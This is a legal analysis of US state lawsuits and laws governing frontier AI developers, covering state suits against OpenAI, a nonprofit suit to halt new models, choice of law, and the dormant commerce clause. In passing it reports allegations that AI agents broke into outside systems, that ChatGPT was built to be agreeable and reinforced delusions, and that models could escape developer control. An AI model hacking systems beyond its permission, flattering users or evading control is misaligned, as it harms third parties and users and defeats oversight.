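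Penalties counted per model are harder to divide among states, because the same model serves every state. A single fine for failing to publish a required document is fairly safe, since the company owed that duty to the state and the amount does not grow with its sales elsewhere. A state that fined Larkfield for every model it had ever trained, including some never offered there, would be much closer to what Alabama did. New York's territorial scope clause rules out fines for models never offered in the state, but courts in California and Illinois would have to set that limit themselves.

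### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint's ten counts include claims under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged suicides, aided mass shooters and collected data from young children without their parents' consent.

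The Florida Attorney General bases jurisdiction on ChatGPT's millions of users in the state and the revenue they bring in, which should be enough under *Ford*. Jurisdiction over Altman personally is less certain. Florida's supreme court held in *Doe v. Thompson* (1993) that what an executive does outside Florida for a company does not by itself give the state's courts jurisdiction over the executive. Courts have made exceptions for fraud and other intentional wrongs, and Florida accuses Altman of willful conduct.

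Florida seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users in Florida alone, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose anything near that, but the possibility gives Florida leverage in settlement talks.

OpenAI first moved the case to federal court. Companies can often do this when a plaintiff from another state sues them, but a state does not count as a citizen of any state for that purpose. Florida had also expressly disclaimed any federal claim. In September a federal judge sent the case back, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. The judge found that the claims did not become federal merely because some of them cited a federal children's privacy law, and that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that rare doctrine,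 federal law takes over a subject so fully that even a state-law claim counts as federal. OpenAI can still argue in the Florida court that federal law overrides particular claims.

The June complaint asked the court to end unlawful practices "in the State of Florida." On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for much more in a motion for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. It would also restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and its prolonging of conversations. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the motion's phrase as "third-party approved safety guardrails." The order's effect would depend heavily on who that third party was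 and what standard it applied.

Florida's evidence consists largely of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, including an Australian health department site and systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The motion also relies on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by models. Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

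OpenAI replied publicly that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company." It had also recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI can argue that the pause means there is no emergency, while Florida can answer that a company which stops voluntarily can start again the next day, and that an order would only require OpenAI to do what it has already said it will do. OpenAI could also invoke the First Amendment against the limits on how ChatGPT talks. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

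### Eight more states

On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

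These suits, too, rest on consumer protection law. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers.

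If Montana is one of the states seeking to restrict development, OpenAI could invoke Montana's own right-to-compute law against it.

The states' cases against OpenAI are at an early stage and may never reach a verdict. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that they followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. In a settlement, a company can agree to change its product everywhere, including in states whose courts could not have ordered the change. A group of states with modest legal powers over OpenAI could therefore still change the product that people in other states use.

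### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

Private groups have requested the broadest court order. On November 12, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

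The groups' main claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The groups also claim public nuisance and quote the executives' warnings, including a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there is about a 25 percent chance of AI's future going very badly.

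Jurisdiction is the easy part of this case. A California court can hear any claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because all four have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. If the two SpaceX entities have their home elsewhere, the groups would have to show that the court has specific jurisdiction over them.

No defendant had filed a response by November 13, but several defenses are likely. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, and the companies will probably dispute that these groups did so. They may also argue that the legislature dealt with catastrophic risk in SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. A 1999 decision of the same court weakens that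 argument, because it protects a practice from such suits only if the legislature clearly permitted the practice or barred the suit, and SB 53 contains no provision allowing developers to build whatever they disclose. The companies' best defense is perhaps that California courts can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex policy questions that belong to the legislature, since whether to halt an industry is a very complex policy question.

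A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A court order to stop would protect them from that claim, since a company that stops because a judge ordered it to has not conspired with anyone.

### Whether an order against development can stop at the state line

OpenAI could obey most of what Florida wants in Florida alone.

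| Order Florida seeks | Could OpenAI limit its compliance to Florida? |
|---|---|
| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Yes, by checking users' ages and locations |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent | Yes, for users in Florida |
| Restrict first-person language and tactics that prolong conversations | Yes, with a separate version for Florida |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety | Partly, because its public statements reach every state |
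| Develop no new models without independent guardrails | No, because it trains each model once for all states |

The court could issue a narrower order in place of the last one, forbidding OpenAI to offer any new model in Florida without approved guardrails. OpenAI would then have to accept the guardrails or offer only its older models in Florida. People in Ohio would notice a change only if OpenAI accepted the guardrails.

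Florida can reply that this would not protect Floridians from the danger it alleges. An agent that escapes from a computer in California or Texas can break into a hospital in Tampa whether or not OpenAI sells anything in Florida. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction against two Tennessee companies whose fumes were destroying its forests. A court with jurisdiction over a defendant can also order it to stop doing something elsewhere. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld a federal court's power to order a Texas resident to stop putting the Bulova name on watches in Mexico City.

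OpenAI would argue that both precedents differ from Florida's case. Georgia sued in the US Supreme Court, which had no stake in either state, while Florida is asking its own court to apply its own law. The watch case rested on a federal statute that Congress could extend abroad. *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987) may be a closer precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Vermont landowners could not use Vermont's nuisance law against a paper mill in New York, only New York's. The Court relied on the federal Clean Water Act, and Congress has passed nothing like it for AI, but the Court was also concerned that a single plant would otherwise have to satisfy the conflicting rules of several states.

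OpenAI can also argue that the order does not fit the alleged deception. If the company deceived consumers in Florida, the court can stop the deception, but training a model in another state deceives nobody and is lawful there. *BMW* and *State Farm* limited punishment, not injunctions. But judges enforce injunctions with fines for contempt, and fines meant to stop lawful training in Texas would look much like the sanctions the Supreme Court forbade. The incidents in the motion do not help Florida much on this point. They show that agents can cause harm far from where a company runs them, but the best-known victims were Hugging Face and an Australian government site, not Florida consumers.

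The narrower order is much easier to defend, and a cautious judge would probably choose it if Florida proved its case. The San Francisco court has less need to limit its order this way, because a California judge would be applying California law to decisions that managers make in California. The order would affect the rest of the country much as closing a factory that ships to every state would.

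The number of suits matters too, because a developer that wins in one state gains no protection in the next. If five courts each had a one-in-ten chance of ordering a halt to development and decided independently, the chance of at least one such order would be about 41 percent. Courts read each other's opinions, so the true figure would differ, but a company that trains one model for the whole country would still have to win every case to avoid a halt.

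## Which state's law decides a private claim

When Florida seeks penalties from OpenAI, it relies on its own statutes, and the judge does not consider whether California's would fit the case better. Courts have long declined to enforce other states' penal laws, so California, New York and Illinois will each normally sue under their own frontier AI law. In a private claim, however, a court may apply another state's law. When the Illinois victim sues Larkfield in Chicago, the judge may conclude that California's liability rules govern the case and award damages under them.

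Choice of law therefore matters for injury claims but not for most duties under the state frontier laws. Whether Larkfield owes New York an incident report depends on the wording of New York's statute and on the Constitution, and no court will excuse the company because Illinois had a closer connection to the accident. Retaliation against whistleblowers is an exception because California's law lets employees sue over it themselves, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. If Larkfield fired an engineer in Texas for reporting a catastrophic risk, a court might have to decide whether California law protects that engineer.

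Injury claims are likely to matter more. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that tort law, the body of rules on compensation for injuries, will largely govern frontier AI until legislatures regulate its development more closely. Tort law differs by state, and some of the differences already concern AI. For example, according to the law firm Baker Botts, California law has barred developers since January 2026 from arguing in their defense that the AI system, rather than the company, caused the harm.

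### From the place of injury to the closest connection

Until the 1960s, American courts generally applied the law of the state where the injury occurred. In an 1892 Alabama case, a brakeman from Alabama who worked for an Alabama railroad was injured in Mississippi when a defective link between two cars broke. His coworkers had overlooked the defect in Alabama. Alabama law would have made the railroad pay, but Mississippi law would not. Alabama's supreme court applied Mississippi law because the link broke there. About ten states, including Alabama and Georgia, still follow this rule for torts. The rule is at least predictable, since courts in these states would apply Illinois law to the victim's claim no matter where Larkfield had made its mistakes.

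The rule works badly when the injury's location is a coincidence, or when there is no single location. If Larkfield's model spread a false accusation about someone, it could damage that person's reputation in all fifty states. The American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. The institute abandoned the rule in its second Restatement on conflicts of law, published in 1971. Its *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement* explains that the state of injury sometimes has only "a slight relationship" to the events and the people involved.

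Under the Second Restatement, a court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the events and the parties. It considers where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them was centered. It then weighs these contacts in light of the states' policies, the parties' expectations and similar factors. The court does this separately for each issue, so one state's law may decide whether Larkfield is liable and another's whether it must pay punitive damages. More states use this method than any other. Texas is one of them, as George and Phillips explain in *Conflict of Laws* (2015). But the American Law Institute concedes in the official comments to its *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* that the test "does not furnish precise answers."

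Illinois has made the method more predictable by starting with a strong presumption in favor of the law of the place of injury. In *Townsend v. Sears* (2007), a riding lawn tractor severely injured a boy in Michigan, where his family lived and had bought the tractor. The family sued in Illinois, where Sears had its headquarters, hoping for that state's more generous law. The Illinois Supreme Court held that Michigan law applied. The presumption can give way when the location of the injury is a coincidence. In one case, a truck driver fell from his cab in California and sued a company with its headquarters in Illinois. The Illinois Appellate Court applied Texas law because he lived in Texas and had bought and serviced the truck there.

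Illinois courts do this analysis only if the difference between the laws would change the outcome. It clearly would have changed the outcome of *In re Tepezza Products Liability*, a 2024 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois over a patient's drug claim. Michigan had for years protected the makers of federally approved drugs from most such suits, and Illinois had not. A law protecting AI developers that comply with safety rules would create the same kind of conflict.

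### Governmental interests

California courts use governmental interest analysis, which grew out of law professor Brainerd Currie's work in the 1950s. The court first checks whether the states' laws differ on the issue. If they do, it considers the purpose of each state's rule and whether applying the rule to the case would serve that purpose. If only one state's rule would serve its purpose, lawyers call the conflict false, and the court applies that state's law.

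*Reich v. Purcell* (1967) was a false conflict. A Californian's car collided with an Ohio family's car in Missouri, killing the mother and one of her children. Missouri limited damages for a death to $25,000, and Ohio had no limit. California's supreme court reasoned that Missouri's limit existed mainly to protect Missouri residents and that none were involved in the case, so it applied Ohio law.

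In a true conflict, both states have a real interest in applying their law. California courts then apply the law of the state whose policy would be impaired more if the court set it aside, a test known as comparative impairment. In principle, judges do not consider which state has the better policy.

New York considers both state interests and geography. Its courts distinguish rules that regulate conduct, such as a speed limit, from rules that determine who bears a loss, such as a cap on damages. For conduct rules, they usually apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred. For loss rules, they apply the law of the parties' common home state, but if the parties come from states with different rules, they normally apply the law of the place of injury. The law professor William Reppy found that many courts that officially follow the Second Restatement have borrowed part of this approach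 by looking for a common home state in disputes over who bears a loss.

The American Law Institute has been working on a Third Restatement for more than a decade. Its *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022) describes a two-step method. A court first determines which states' laws cover the facts, and if more than one does and they conflict, it decides which has priority. The Institute's members approved another part, including the chapter on contracts, on May 18, 2026, according to its *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026). The project was still unfinished that summer, when *The ALI Reporter* (2026) listed it alongside a separate project on civil liability for AI. Lawyers may already cite the approved parts as the Institute's position, but no court has to follow them. Luke Meier objects in *Simplifying Choice-of-Law Interest Analysis* that the draft still gives judges no guide for deciding when a state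 has an interest, a question that often decides the case.

### The recorded calls in *Kearney*

The California Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* is a good example of a true conflict. Two Californians with accounts at the Atlanta office of Salomon Smith Barney, a brokerage firm, discovered that brokers there had recorded their calls without telling them. California law generally required everyone on a call to consent to the recording, while Georgia law required only one person's consent, which could be the broker's. The two clients sued in San Francisco on behalf of all the office's California clients, seeking an order against the practice and money for the past recordings.

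Two lower courts ruled for the brokerage. The appeals court thought applying California law would "bless a legalistic gotcha" against a firm that had obeyed the law where it worked.

California's supreme court first confirmed that the two laws differed and that both covered calls between the states. The clients argued that the conflict was false because Georgia's statute protected privacy, which nobody in Georgia had lost. The court disagreed because the statute also defined what people in Georgia could lawfully do, and the state had an interest in letting them rely on it.

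The court then compared the harm to each state's policy. If Georgia law applied, companies could secretly record Californians by answering the phone in another state, and local companies that obeyed California's rule would be at a disadvantage. If California law applied, Georgia would lose little. Its law did not require anyone to record in secret, and the brokers could still record every call if they told their California clients at the start. They could identify those clients by using caller ID or asking where they were. The court therefore applied California law, but only to future calls. It refused damages for past recordings because a company could reasonably have been unsure which state's law applied.

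The reasoning favors a stricter state's law when the more lenient state permits the conduct but doesn't require it, and the company can change its conduct for the stricter state's residents alone. Larkfield could easily warn Californians that it stores their conversations. This reasoning is harder to apply to a rule about how Larkfield trains its model, because the company can't train the model differently for Californians. Liability for injuries falls between these two cases. Damages compensate only the people who sue, but avoiding the next claim may require changing the model for everyone.

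### The constitutional minimum

The Constitution lets states choose among these methods, but it limits when a court can apply its own state's law. In *Home Insurance v. Dick* (1930), a Mexican company had insured a tugboat in Mexican waters under a policy that required any lawsuit within a year. The owner sued in Texas after the year had passed, and the Texas courts applied a Texas statute that voided such short deadlines. The Supreme Court reversed because nobody had made or performed any part of the contract in Texas, and the owner's formal residence there was not enough to justify applying Texas law.

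The Supreme Court required little more in *Allstate v. Hague* (1981), when it upheld the use of Minnesota law in a dispute over a Wisconsin man's insurance. Ralph Hague had died in a motorcycle accident in Wisconsin. His insurance covered three cars for $15,000 each, and Minnesota law, unlike Wisconsin's, let his widow add the three amounts and claim $45,000. Minnesota's connections to the case were that Hague had commuted to a job there, his widow had since moved there, and Allstate did business there. Four justices wrote that a state must have significant contacts with the case that create state interests, so that applying its law is neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair.

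*Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985) separated this test from personal jurisdiction. About 28,000 owners of gas rights sued Phillips in Kansas for interest on late payments. About 97 percent of them, and more than 99 percent of the leases, had no apparent connection with Kansas. The Supreme Court held that Kansas could hear all the claims but could not apply its own law to all of them if that law conflicted with other states' laws.

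All four states linked to Larkfield's case would probably pass this test. Idaho, where Larkfield merely has customers, could not apply its own law to the Illinois victim's claim. The constitutional limit therefore excludes most states, but it does not determine which of the four states' laws applies.

### A liability shield and strict liability

Legislators have proposed opposite rules on whether frontier developers should pay for disasters. The separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would shield developers who publish safety documents from liability when, for example, a model materially enables a chemical attack that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill also accepts compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so Larkfield could perhaps qualify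 for the Illinois shield by following California's law. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, Anthropic opposed it, and experts thought it unlikely to pass.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that any state could adopt, takes the opposite approach. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable even if they had been careful. The bill's threshold for injuries is 500 people. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), introduced in February, would also impose liability regardless of care, but not for harm that a user intended. TechNet (2026), an industry group, told Rhode Island's legislators that their bill would make the state "a national outlier."

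Suppose the New York user makes a chemical weapon with help from Larkfield's model and releases it in Illinois, where it seriously injures 600 people, including the victim. Larkfield had published its safety documents, followed them and taken reasonable care. Larkfield owes nothing under the shield but full damages under the model bill.

In the first case, Illinois adopts strict liability and Texas, where Larkfield trained the model, adopts the shield. Illinois courts would apply Illinois law, and so would courts that follow the place of injury. New York courts would probably do the same, because they use the place of injury to decide when the victim and the company come from different states whose laws conflict.

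A California court would have to compare the states' interests, and *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976) is the most useful precedent. A Nevada casino served alcohol to a drunk customer, who then injured a Californian on a California road. The casino was liable under California law but not under Nevada law. California's supreme court applied California law because the casino had advertised for Californian customers and knew they would drive home. Larkfield likewise sells its model in Illinois and can expect some of the harm to occur there. It would answer that the attacker was a New York customer, so its business in Illinois had nothing to do with the attack. It could also point out that it would not be liable under California's ordinary negligence law. Still, ignoring Illinois's policy of compensating people hurt in Illinois would seriously undermine that policy, so Larkfield would probably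 have to pay.

A liability shield in the state where a company trains its models would therefore do little to protect the company. Texas could order its own courts to apply the shield in every case, but the victim would then sue in another state.

If the laws were reversed, so that Illinois had the shield and California had strict liability, courts in Illinois would apply the shield, and courts in New York and Texas probably would too. The result in California is much less certain. Under an older line of cases, the conflict might be false. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), California's supreme court held that Mexico had no interest in limiting what a Mexican family could recover from California drivers. One could argue that Illinois likewise has no interest in preventing its own resident from recovering from a California company.

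The Supreme Court of California weakened that argument in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man had been exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma for two weeks in 1957 while workers installed a boiler, and he became ill decades later in California. Oklahoma law barred such claims after ten years, but California law allowed his. The boiler's maker came from neither state. The court held that a state which limits business liability ordinarily does so to attract outside companies as well as to protect local ones, so Oklahoma had a real interest in protecting the boiler's maker. It applied Oklahoma law because it found that applying California law would harm Oklahoma's policy more than applying Oklahoma law would harm California's.

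If the Illinois shield has the same purpose, it covers Larkfield and creates a true conflict. In the Oklahoma case, the argument for California law rested mainly on the plaintiff's later move to California, as FindLaw's *Choice-of-Law Issue Addressed In Asbestos Case* (2010) recounts. Larkfield's managers, by contrast, decided in California to release the model, and *Hurtado* recognized a state's interest in deterring harmful conduct within its borders. Larkfield also could not easily claim the leniency that the brokerage received in *Kearney*, because the brokers had relied on the law of the state where they worked. A California court therefore seems somewhat more likely to impose strict liability than to apply the shield.

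| Where the victim sues | How the court chooses | Illinois has strict liability, Texas has the shield | Illinois has the shield, California has strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Strong presumption for the place of injury | Larkfield pays | Larkfield pays nothing |
| San Francisco | Comparative impairment | Larkfield probably pays | Uncertain, but Larkfield more likely pays |
| New York City | Place of injury as a tiebreaker | Larkfield probably pays | Larkfield probably pays nothing |
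| Dallas | Most significant relationship | Larkfield probably pays, unless Texas orders its courts to apply the shield | Larkfield probably pays nothing |
| Atlanta, if the court had jurisdiction | Place of injury | Larkfield pays | Larkfield pays nothing |

### How the choice of court changes the result

Plaintiffs choose where to sue, so the victims would all prefer San Francisco if only Illinois had the shield. Suppose each of the 600 lost $1 million, and 200 of them sued in San Francisco and 400 in Chicago. If the San Francisco court applied strict liability and the Chicago court applied the shield, Larkfield would owe the San Francisco plaintiffs $200 million and the Chicago plaintiffs nothing, although the same weapon injured them all.

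Moving the cases to federal court would not help Larkfield avoid California's method. Since 1941, federal courts deciding claims under state law have had to use the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. If Larkfield then had a case transferred from San Francisco to a federal court in Chicago for convenience, California's rules would normally still apply. Courts can generally use their own state's deadlines for filing a lawsuit, although most states have statutes that sometimes require courts to apply a shorter deadline from the state where the claim arose.

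A legislature can make the result more certain by telling its courts when to apply a statute. Under the Second Restatement, a court follows such an instruction from its own legislature if the Constitution permits. The Future of Life Institute's model bill includes a broad instruction that covers harm to a state's residents, harm within the state, and any case in which the AI model was available or accessible there. If California enacted that clause, a San Francisco court could apply strict liability to the Illinois attack without comparing the states' interests. The managers' decisions in California would give the state the connection to the case that the Constitution requires.

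If Rhode Island enacted the same clause, its wording would also cover the Illinois attack, merely because Rhode Islanders could use the model. *Shutts* would prevent the state from applying the clause to victims who had no connection with Rhode Island. The state could still apply it to its own residents who were harmed in the state, and a frontier developer could not avoid that liability by locating its offices elsewhere.

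### Terms of service

Larkfield would prefer to settle the question in advance, so its terms of service could provide that California law applies to every dispute and that only courts in San Francisco may hear one. Under the Second Restatement, courts generally enforce such a choice of law. They refuse if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the transaction and the parties had no other reasonable basis for choosing it. They can also refuse if applying the chosen state's law would violate a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest and whose law would otherwise apply.

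Larkfield's headquarters are reason enough to choose California law. Texas law would also be a plausible choice because Larkfield trains its models there, but if Texas had the shield, an Illinois court might refuse to apply it to an Illinois user who was hurt. A clause that applies California law only to "these terms" may not cover an injury claim, while one that covers every claim related to the service usually would. Choosing California law could also hurt Larkfield if California later made developers strictly liable.

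The Illinois victim never agreed to Larkfield's contract with its New York user, so the contract does not bind the victim or take away any right to rely on Illinois law. Courts sometimes hold people to contracts they did not sign, for example when they claim benefits under the contract, but someone injured by a weapon is not claiming any benefit from the attacker's subscription. The position is less certain for the family of a user who died, because some states treat the family's claim as derived from the user's and enforce the user's agreements against it, while others treat it as independent.

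The difference matters because the state frontier laws mainly address disasters, and most people hurt in a disaster would probably not be parties to the contract. Larkfield can use its terms to make ordinary customer disputes more predictable, but not the largest claims it might face.

The model bill would also override contract terms that require arbitration or choose the governing law or the court in advance. A court in a state that enacted it would probably disregard Larkfield's choice of law for claims under the act. A court in another state would not have to disregard it, though it might treat the override as evidence of a fundamental policy of the enacting state. The override of arbitration terms would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements and preempts state laws that prohibit them.

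### One state's safety law as evidence in another

Suppose neither the shield nor strict liability exists, and the victim has to prove that Larkfield was careless. Larkfield promised in its safety framework to test each new model for its ability to help make chemical weapons, but skipped the test. That violates California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The victim can't collect California's fine, but can argue in Chicago that the violation shows negligence.

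Many states treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the legislature meant to prevent that kind of harm and protect people like the plaintiff. Illinois courts instead treat it as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. A court can use another state's statute to judge the defendant's conduct. A Michigan judge hearing a case about a collision in Ohio would use Ohio's speed limit, and an Illinois judge could use California's statute to evaluate decisions that Larkfield made in San Francisco.

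Larkfield would object that California chose fines as the penalty and did not provide for damages. But in *Bernhard*, Nevada had made it a crime to serve a drunk customer but did not make the tavern compensate the people he injured. California's court imposed liability anyway, under its own law. So a state that leaves damages out of a safety statute doesn't always prevent another state from awarding them for the same conduct. New York and Illinois ban private suits under their frontier laws, which would give Larkfield a stronger argument against using those laws to establish negligence automatically.

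The violation must also have caused the injury. A failure to test the model could meet this requirement, because testing might have led Larkfield to block the instructions for the weapon. If Larkfield's only violation was filing a report with California two days late, after the attack, the statute would not help the victim.

Plaintiffs will find it harder to use a statute that did not apply to the conduct. Suppose a similar attack injures someone in Ohio in 2028, and the plaintiff argues that Larkfield was negligent because it had not hired the outside auditor that Illinois requires. An Ohio court applying Ohio law would not have to adopt Illinois's standard, but it might let the jury hear about the requirement as evidence that audits were practical and that other developers used them. Larkfield would reply that this would let Illinois set Ohio's safety rules, and the judge could exclude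 the evidence if it seemed likely to mislead the jury.

Complying with every frontier law would not fully protect Larkfield either. Courts usually treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more, especially when the statute lets the company write its own standard. Plaintiffs could use the published framework even in states without a frontier law. A jury in Ohio could compare Larkfield's promises with its conduct without applying California's statute.

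## When a state law burdens interstate commerce too much

Choice-of-law rules determine which state's law governs a claim for damages, but they leave state frontier AI laws in force. A developer that wants one struck down has to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have relied heavily on the dormant commerce clause, under which a state law can be invalid because it favors local businesses or burdens interstate commerce too much.

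### A limit that judges inferred

The Constitution doesn't say what states may do about interstate commerce when Congress hasn't acted, so judges had to decide. Justice Gorsuch traces the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Before the Constitution, Rhode Island put a special tax on imported New England rum, Connecticut charged duties on goods from every other state, and Virginia taxed ships arriving from other states. In 1824 Chief Justice Marshall saw "great force" in the argument that the commerce clause by itself barred some state laws. By 1880 the Court had settled on the core of the modern rule, that a state may not build up its own commerce by burdening other states' businesses. The Court added that a state may still keep out goods it considers harmful, provided it doesn't discriminate.

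Some justices have never accepted the doctrine. The clause gives Congress a power and does not forbid the states anything, so in their view judges made up the prohibition. Most of them still think the Constitution bars discrimination, but under other clauses. Justice Clarence Thomas has pointed to the clause that stops states from taxing imports, and Justice Antonin Scalia pointed to the one that gives citizens of each state the privileges of citizens in the others. Neither clause would help Larkfield much under current law, because the Court applies the first only to imports from foreign countries and does not treat corporations as citizens under the second.

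### Discrimination against outsiders

A state law discriminates against interstate commerce if it treats out-of-state businesses worse than their local competitors. Courts almost always strike down such laws. The lawyer Paul Mezzina gives two examples in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). New Jersey closed its landfills to garbage from other states, and Hawaii gave tax breaks to liquor made from Hawaiian crops.

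The main duties in the three frontier laws apply to developers from anywhere. New York's exemption for research at in-state colleges and universities comes closest to open discrimination against other states. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model could challenge the exemption despite being a nonprofit, because the Supreme Court applied the rule against such discrimination to charities in 1997. But a judge who agreed could either extend the exemption to all universities or strike it out, and neither would help Larkfield.

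A law can also discriminate through its effects. The computing threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold might matter here because most of the companies above them are based outside New York and Illinois.

A state law is not unconstitutional just because its burden falls on out-of-state companies. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations in the state. Maryland had no oil producers, so the law burdened only outsiders. But out-of-state companies could also own the independent stations that stood to gain, and as far as anyone could tell, the law would only move business from one group of outsiders to another.

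A threshold becomes suspicious when it spares every local competitor. Massachusetts once let wineries producing up to 30,000 gallons a year sell through more channels than larger ones could. All of the state's own wineries were under the limit, and a federal appeals court struck the law down in 2010. Another appeals court upheld a similar limit in Arizona the same year because the challengers had not proved that it favored Arizona's wineries in practice. Larkfield would therefore need to find competitors in New York or Illinois that escape the law because of the threshold. It would have a stronger argument against the revenue threshold than against the computing threshold, because lower revenue doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous, while computing power at least tracks how capable a model is. Still, a developer in Texas with $400 million in revenue gets the same relief as one in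 New York.

The argument is weakest against California, because SB 53 mostly burdens the state's own companies. Courts worry about discrimination partly because outsiders have no vote and little influence in the state that regulates them. When a law also hurts powerful local businesses, their opposition in the legislature can protect outsiders too. Out-of-state developers have less of this protection in New York and Illinois.

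*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, concedes that few recent AI proposals explicitly discriminate against out-of-state companies. It suggests that large companies may still push for costly rules in their home state to hold back challengers from elsewhere. SB 53 would be poorly suited to that purpose, since it puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies and spares their smaller rivals in every state.

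### Cantaloupes in Arizona

An even-handed law can still fail under Pike balancing, a test that comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, a farming company grew unusually good cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, and sent them in bulk to its packing sheds in Blythe, California, 31 miles away. The boxes carried the name of the California packer. In 1968 the Arizona official in charge of produce standards ordered the company to pack the melons before they left the state. The company had no packing shed in Parker, and building one would take months and cost about $200,000. In the meantime it stood to lose a crop worth $700,000.

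The Supreme Court ruled for the company. Under the test in its opinion (available on FindLaw), courts uphold an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose and only incidental effects on interstate commerce unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." They also consider whether the state could have achieved its purpose as well with less effect on interstate trade. The Court accepted that Arizona had a legitimate interest in letting buyers know where the fruit came from, but thought it a weak reason to make a company build a plant it didn't need.

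The kind of burden mattered more than the amount. Arizona was making a company do work inside the state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere, and courts are particularly suspicious of such laws. The frontier laws don't require Larkfield to move its testing or its staff. An Illinois rule that only auditors with an office in Chicago could inspect a developer would be much closer to Arizona's order. The Court also noted that the case did not involve safety legislation, where it had long accepted local rules.

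### The pork case

In 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if the breeding pigs lacked room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. The ban applies wherever the farm is. Two farm groups estimated that compliance would raise the cost of producing a pig at the farm by more than $13, or 9.2 percent. Producers would have to spend between $290 million and $348 million to rebuild their pig housing and make up for lost productivity. California consumes about 13 percent of the country's pork.

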